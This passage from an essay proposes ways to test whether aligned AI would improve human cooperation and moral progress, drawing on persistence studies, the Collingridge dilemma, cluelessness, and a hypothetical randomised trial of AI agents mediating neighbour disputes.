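Researchers could agree beforehand on a hidden test and a pass mark for "solved", then study what happens when systems pass, even if some people wouldn't call those systems fully aligned. This is better than defining "solved" by its results, which would make the claim true by definition.

Another difficulty is that the effects may take generations to appear. The plough shaped gender roles over many centuries, while most experiments with AI follow people for weeks or months. A short trial can overstate or understate a lasting effect. One AI's effect on donations had faded after a few months, while one chatbot's influence on moral judgements grew over two weeks.

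### When AI changes the standard

Even a study lasting generations would need a standard for judging its results, and AI may change that standard. Großmann calls this a performative target shift, after research on predictions that alter what they predict. For example, if a navigation app tells every driver that a road will be empty, the road fills up.

Values could change in a similar way. Suppose 80% of people today think leaving an old man with only a machine for company is neglect. Thirty years later, after a generation has grown up with AI companions, 80% think it is good care. A survey would then show that neglect had become much rarer, even if just as many old people went weeks without seeing anyone. This change is moral progress by the later standard but moral decline by today's. More facts about the old man's life might not settle which standard is right.

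Researchers can reduce the problem by recording today's standards and judging later results by both those standards and the ones people hold by then. If fewer carers hit their patients, for instance, conduct has improved by either standard, and AI's influence on people's values can't explain the improvement away. Where the two standards lead to different conclusions, it helps to know how people changed their minds. A new view is easier to trust if the people who adopted it had heard good arguments against it, or if people who rarely used AI came to the same view.

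But older standards can be wrong too, as they were about slavery, so disagreement between old and new standards doesn't show that AI has corrupted anyone. After thirty years, there may also be very few people left who rarely use AI, and they may be unusual in other ways.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described how people may learn what a technology does only when it is too late to do much about it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life.

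A trial of AI bargaining agents with 500 people would be easy to stop, but it couldn't show what happens when everyone has one. Restaurant bookings that nobody intends to keep, for instance, do little damage until many agents make them. If a whole country adopted the agents, researchers could see their full effects, but by then the agents might be hard to withdraw because the courts had dismissed their human mediators and young lawyers had never learnt to negotiate.

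Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling critically review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of current concerns about responsible innovation.

His advice suits AI fairly well. The software may stay easy to change, but lost skills and abandoned institutions are much harder to restore. A government could therefore introduce AI mediators one region at a time, keep human mediators working alongside them, and set a deadline for deciding whether to continue. This costs money, and a country that fears a rival may not want to wait. But it lets people learn from fairly wide use before they give up the alternative.

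### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can judge an action by all its consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit who, some two thousand years ago, spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known this, and Lenman argues that we likewise can't know most of the consequences of what we do.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves thinks that many such cases need not trouble us. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than someone who would stop one. These possibilities balance out in his expectations, so he can act on the consequences he foresees. Greaves has more difficulty with what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them.

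AI that makes agreements easier looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It could help governments avoid wars, but also help conspirators trust each other. Suppose the long-run effect will be either +100 or −100, and the evidence supports any probability of the good outcome between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value could then be anywhere from −40 to +40. If a trial established a short-run benefit of 5, the range would become −35 to +45, and we still wouldn't know whether to expect good or harm overall. MacAskill notes that many people who want to prevent astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless".

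The best reply to the cluelessness objection is to make a smaller claim. Nobody has to add up every later consequence to judge whether aligned AI would help people cooperate over the next twenty years. Some people would add that most effects fade with time, which would make short-run evidence a reasonable guide to the long run too. This is less convincing if AI could lock values or power relations in place, because early effects might then last. Cluelessness is therefore a strong objection to confident claims that alignment would improve the whole future, but a weak one to claims about the next few decades.

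### Neighbouring places and false discoveries

Researchers can get more observations by comparing many places, as Alesina and colleagues did with the plough. But in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examines 27 studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past and argues that such studies often greatly overstate their statistical significance. Sweden and Norway, for example, have similar climates, laws and views about women, so a method that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence. In a shorter article of the same name, Kelly points to a warning sign in these studies: when a place scores higher than the model predicts, its neighbours tend to as well.

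Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated random numbers, one for its past and one for its present, but made each number similar among nearby towns. A sound method should find a significant link between the two numbers about 5% of the time, but a common method that ignores location found one 38% of the time. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

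Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several such studies, defended them in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), objecting that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest result in each paper. One study had found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were better educated. When Kelly tested its simplest result, random noise did better than Protestantism 56% of the time. When Voth used the study's full set of controls, which in effect compare counties within the same district, noise did better only 1% of the time.

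Conley and Kelly's paper largely meets this objection, because it retests one leading result from each of 30 studies with its full controls. After they allowed for geographical trends and for the similarity of neighbouring places, only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The plough study's result was not one of them. Its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the plough had no effect, rose from below 0.001 to 0.18 or 0.28, depending on the correction. In Acharya and colleagues' study of the legacy of American slavery, the *p*-value rose from 0.013 to 0.20.

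Conley and Kelly emphasise that these results don't disprove the studies. An effect may exist even if the data are too weak to measure it. They also retested only one result from each study, which left out the finding about immigrants' children. Voth considers evidence from migrants especially useful because it helps separate inherited beliefs from the effects of geography. Still, the comparison across countries is weaker evidence about the plough than it first appeared.

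Voth, a critic of Kelly, wrote in 2020 that standard corrections were good enough. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, found that false results can survive such corrections when nearby places are very alike. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software that helps other researchers avoid such results by applying Müller and Watson's methods.

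Studies of AI could easily have the same problem. Neighbouring countries will often adopt the same systems at about the same time, and they already share much else. A comparison of forty European countries might therefore contain far fewer than forty independent observations.

### Testing one link at a time

A claim that is too large to test may have parts that aren't. For example, aligned AI might lead to moral progress in the following way:

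1. People trust faithful AI agents enough to use them in disputes.
2. The agents help them reach more agreements.
3. People keep those agreements.
4. The agreements don't harm outsiders.
5. People become more considerate towards others as a result.

If one of these links fails, alignment doesn't lead to moral progress by this route, though it might by another. Confirming each link separately is weaker evidence for the whole route than it seems, because the links may hold for different people. For example, agents might produce more agreements mainly in petty disputes, while only people who settle a serious dispute become more considerate. At least some studies should therefore follow the same people through every link.

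Randomised trials can test each link without confounding, because random assignment doesn't depend on how cooperative people already are. However, many existing experiments compare an AI with a human or with no AI, so they test the effects of AI rather than of alignment. To test alignment, researchers need two systems that are equally capable but differ in how reliably they do what their users want.

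Staggered releases could provide evidence on a larger scale. When a company launches a tool in some regions before others, researchers can compare regions with and without it, much as economists did with the contraceptive pill. But the company may start with regions that are rich or have friendly regulators, and a new version may be more capable as well as better aligned. The company could avoid both problems by choosing the order of regions at random and releasing the improvement in alignment separately.

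Researchers should also choose their measures of cooperation before they see the results. If they try 20 unrelated measures and AI affects none of them, there is still about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Voth recommends registering predictions publicly in advance. He gives the example that one might expect witch hunts to have left lasting prejudice against women in the places that held them. Nobody seems to have published a study showing this, and he suspects that the link may not exist. If researchers registered such studies first, everyone could see how many found no effect.

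People can at least record forecasts about the claim as a whole. A forecaster could state the chance that a particular measure of cooperation will rise by 2040 if AI systems pass an agreed alignment test by 2030, and the chance if they don't. One common method scores a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the systems pass and cooperation doesn't rise, a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.01. But nobody can then score the forecast for the case where the systems fail. Forecasters should therefore also predict the results of smaller trials that have both a treatment and a comparison group. Those who repeatedly get these wrong should be trusted less about the world as a whole.

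### A trial with neighbours' disputes

One such trial could involve 300 towns whose councils help neighbours settle disputes about noise, hedges and boundaries. Like governments, neighbours hide what they want and break promises. But neighbours can usually go to a court to enforce an agreement, which governments usually can't do, so success here would not show that AI could settle disputes between countries.

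Researchers would first sort the towns into 100 sets of three similar towns in the same region, far enough apart that their residents rarely dealt with each other. This would reduce the problem Kelly identified, because each town would be compared with towns that shared most of its regional features. Researchers would then draw lots to decide which town in each set offered neighbours *faithful agents*, which offered *standard agents*, and which offered only its usual human mediators.

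Both versions of the agent would use the same model and bargain equally well when given clear instructions. The faithful version would be trained further to follow its user's wishes and to resist attempts by the other side to take control of it through messages. Before the trial, it would have to do what its user wanted in at least 99% of 5,000 unpublished test cases, compared with about 90% for the standard version. Comparing the two versions would show what better alignment adds, and comparing standard agents with human mediators would show what AI adds.

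The main outcome would be the share of disputes in which the neighbours reached an agreement and were both still keeping it a year later. Inspectors who didn't know which kind of help the neighbours had received would check whether they were keeping it. Researchers would count every dispute, including those where people refused to use an agent, because people who accept one may be more cooperative to begin with.

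With 40 disputes per town, each group would have 4,000. Disputes in the same town tend to turn out alike, so if the correlation within a town is 0.05, the 4,000 would provide about as much information as 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.05), or 1,356, unrelated disputes. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would then be about 3.8 percentage points.

Researchers would announce beforehand that they regarded an improvement of less than 5 points as too small to matter. Suppose these were the results:

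| Help offered | Disputes with an agreement still kept after a year |
|---|---|
| Human mediators only | 40% |
| Standard agents | 46% |
| Faithful agents | 47% |

AI would have helped, but better alignment would have added only 1 point (plausible range about −2.8 to 4.8). Because the whole range is below 5, this result would count against the claim that better alignment noticeably improves cooperation in such disputes. If faithful agents had reached 60% instead, the extra alignment would have been necessary for at least 14 of every 60 lasting agreements, a probability of necessity of at least about 0.23.

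Other measures would test whether better cooperation was also a moral improvement. Researchers would ask other residents of the street whether an agreement had made their lives worse, for example by moving a noisy workshop next to their bedrooms. A year after each dispute, researchers would give both neighbours £20 and let them donate any of it anonymously to a stranger in another town. They would ask people in the towns without AI agents to judge anonymous accounts of how the neighbours had treated each other, because agents would have had less chance to change those people's standards.

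These measures could count against the moral claim even if the faithful agents produced many more lasting agreements. If the agreements harmed other residents more than they benefited the neighbours, the agents would have helped people cooperate at others' expense. If neighbours with faithful agents gave strangers no more than neighbours with standard agents did, there would be no sign that better-aligned AI had made them more altruistic.
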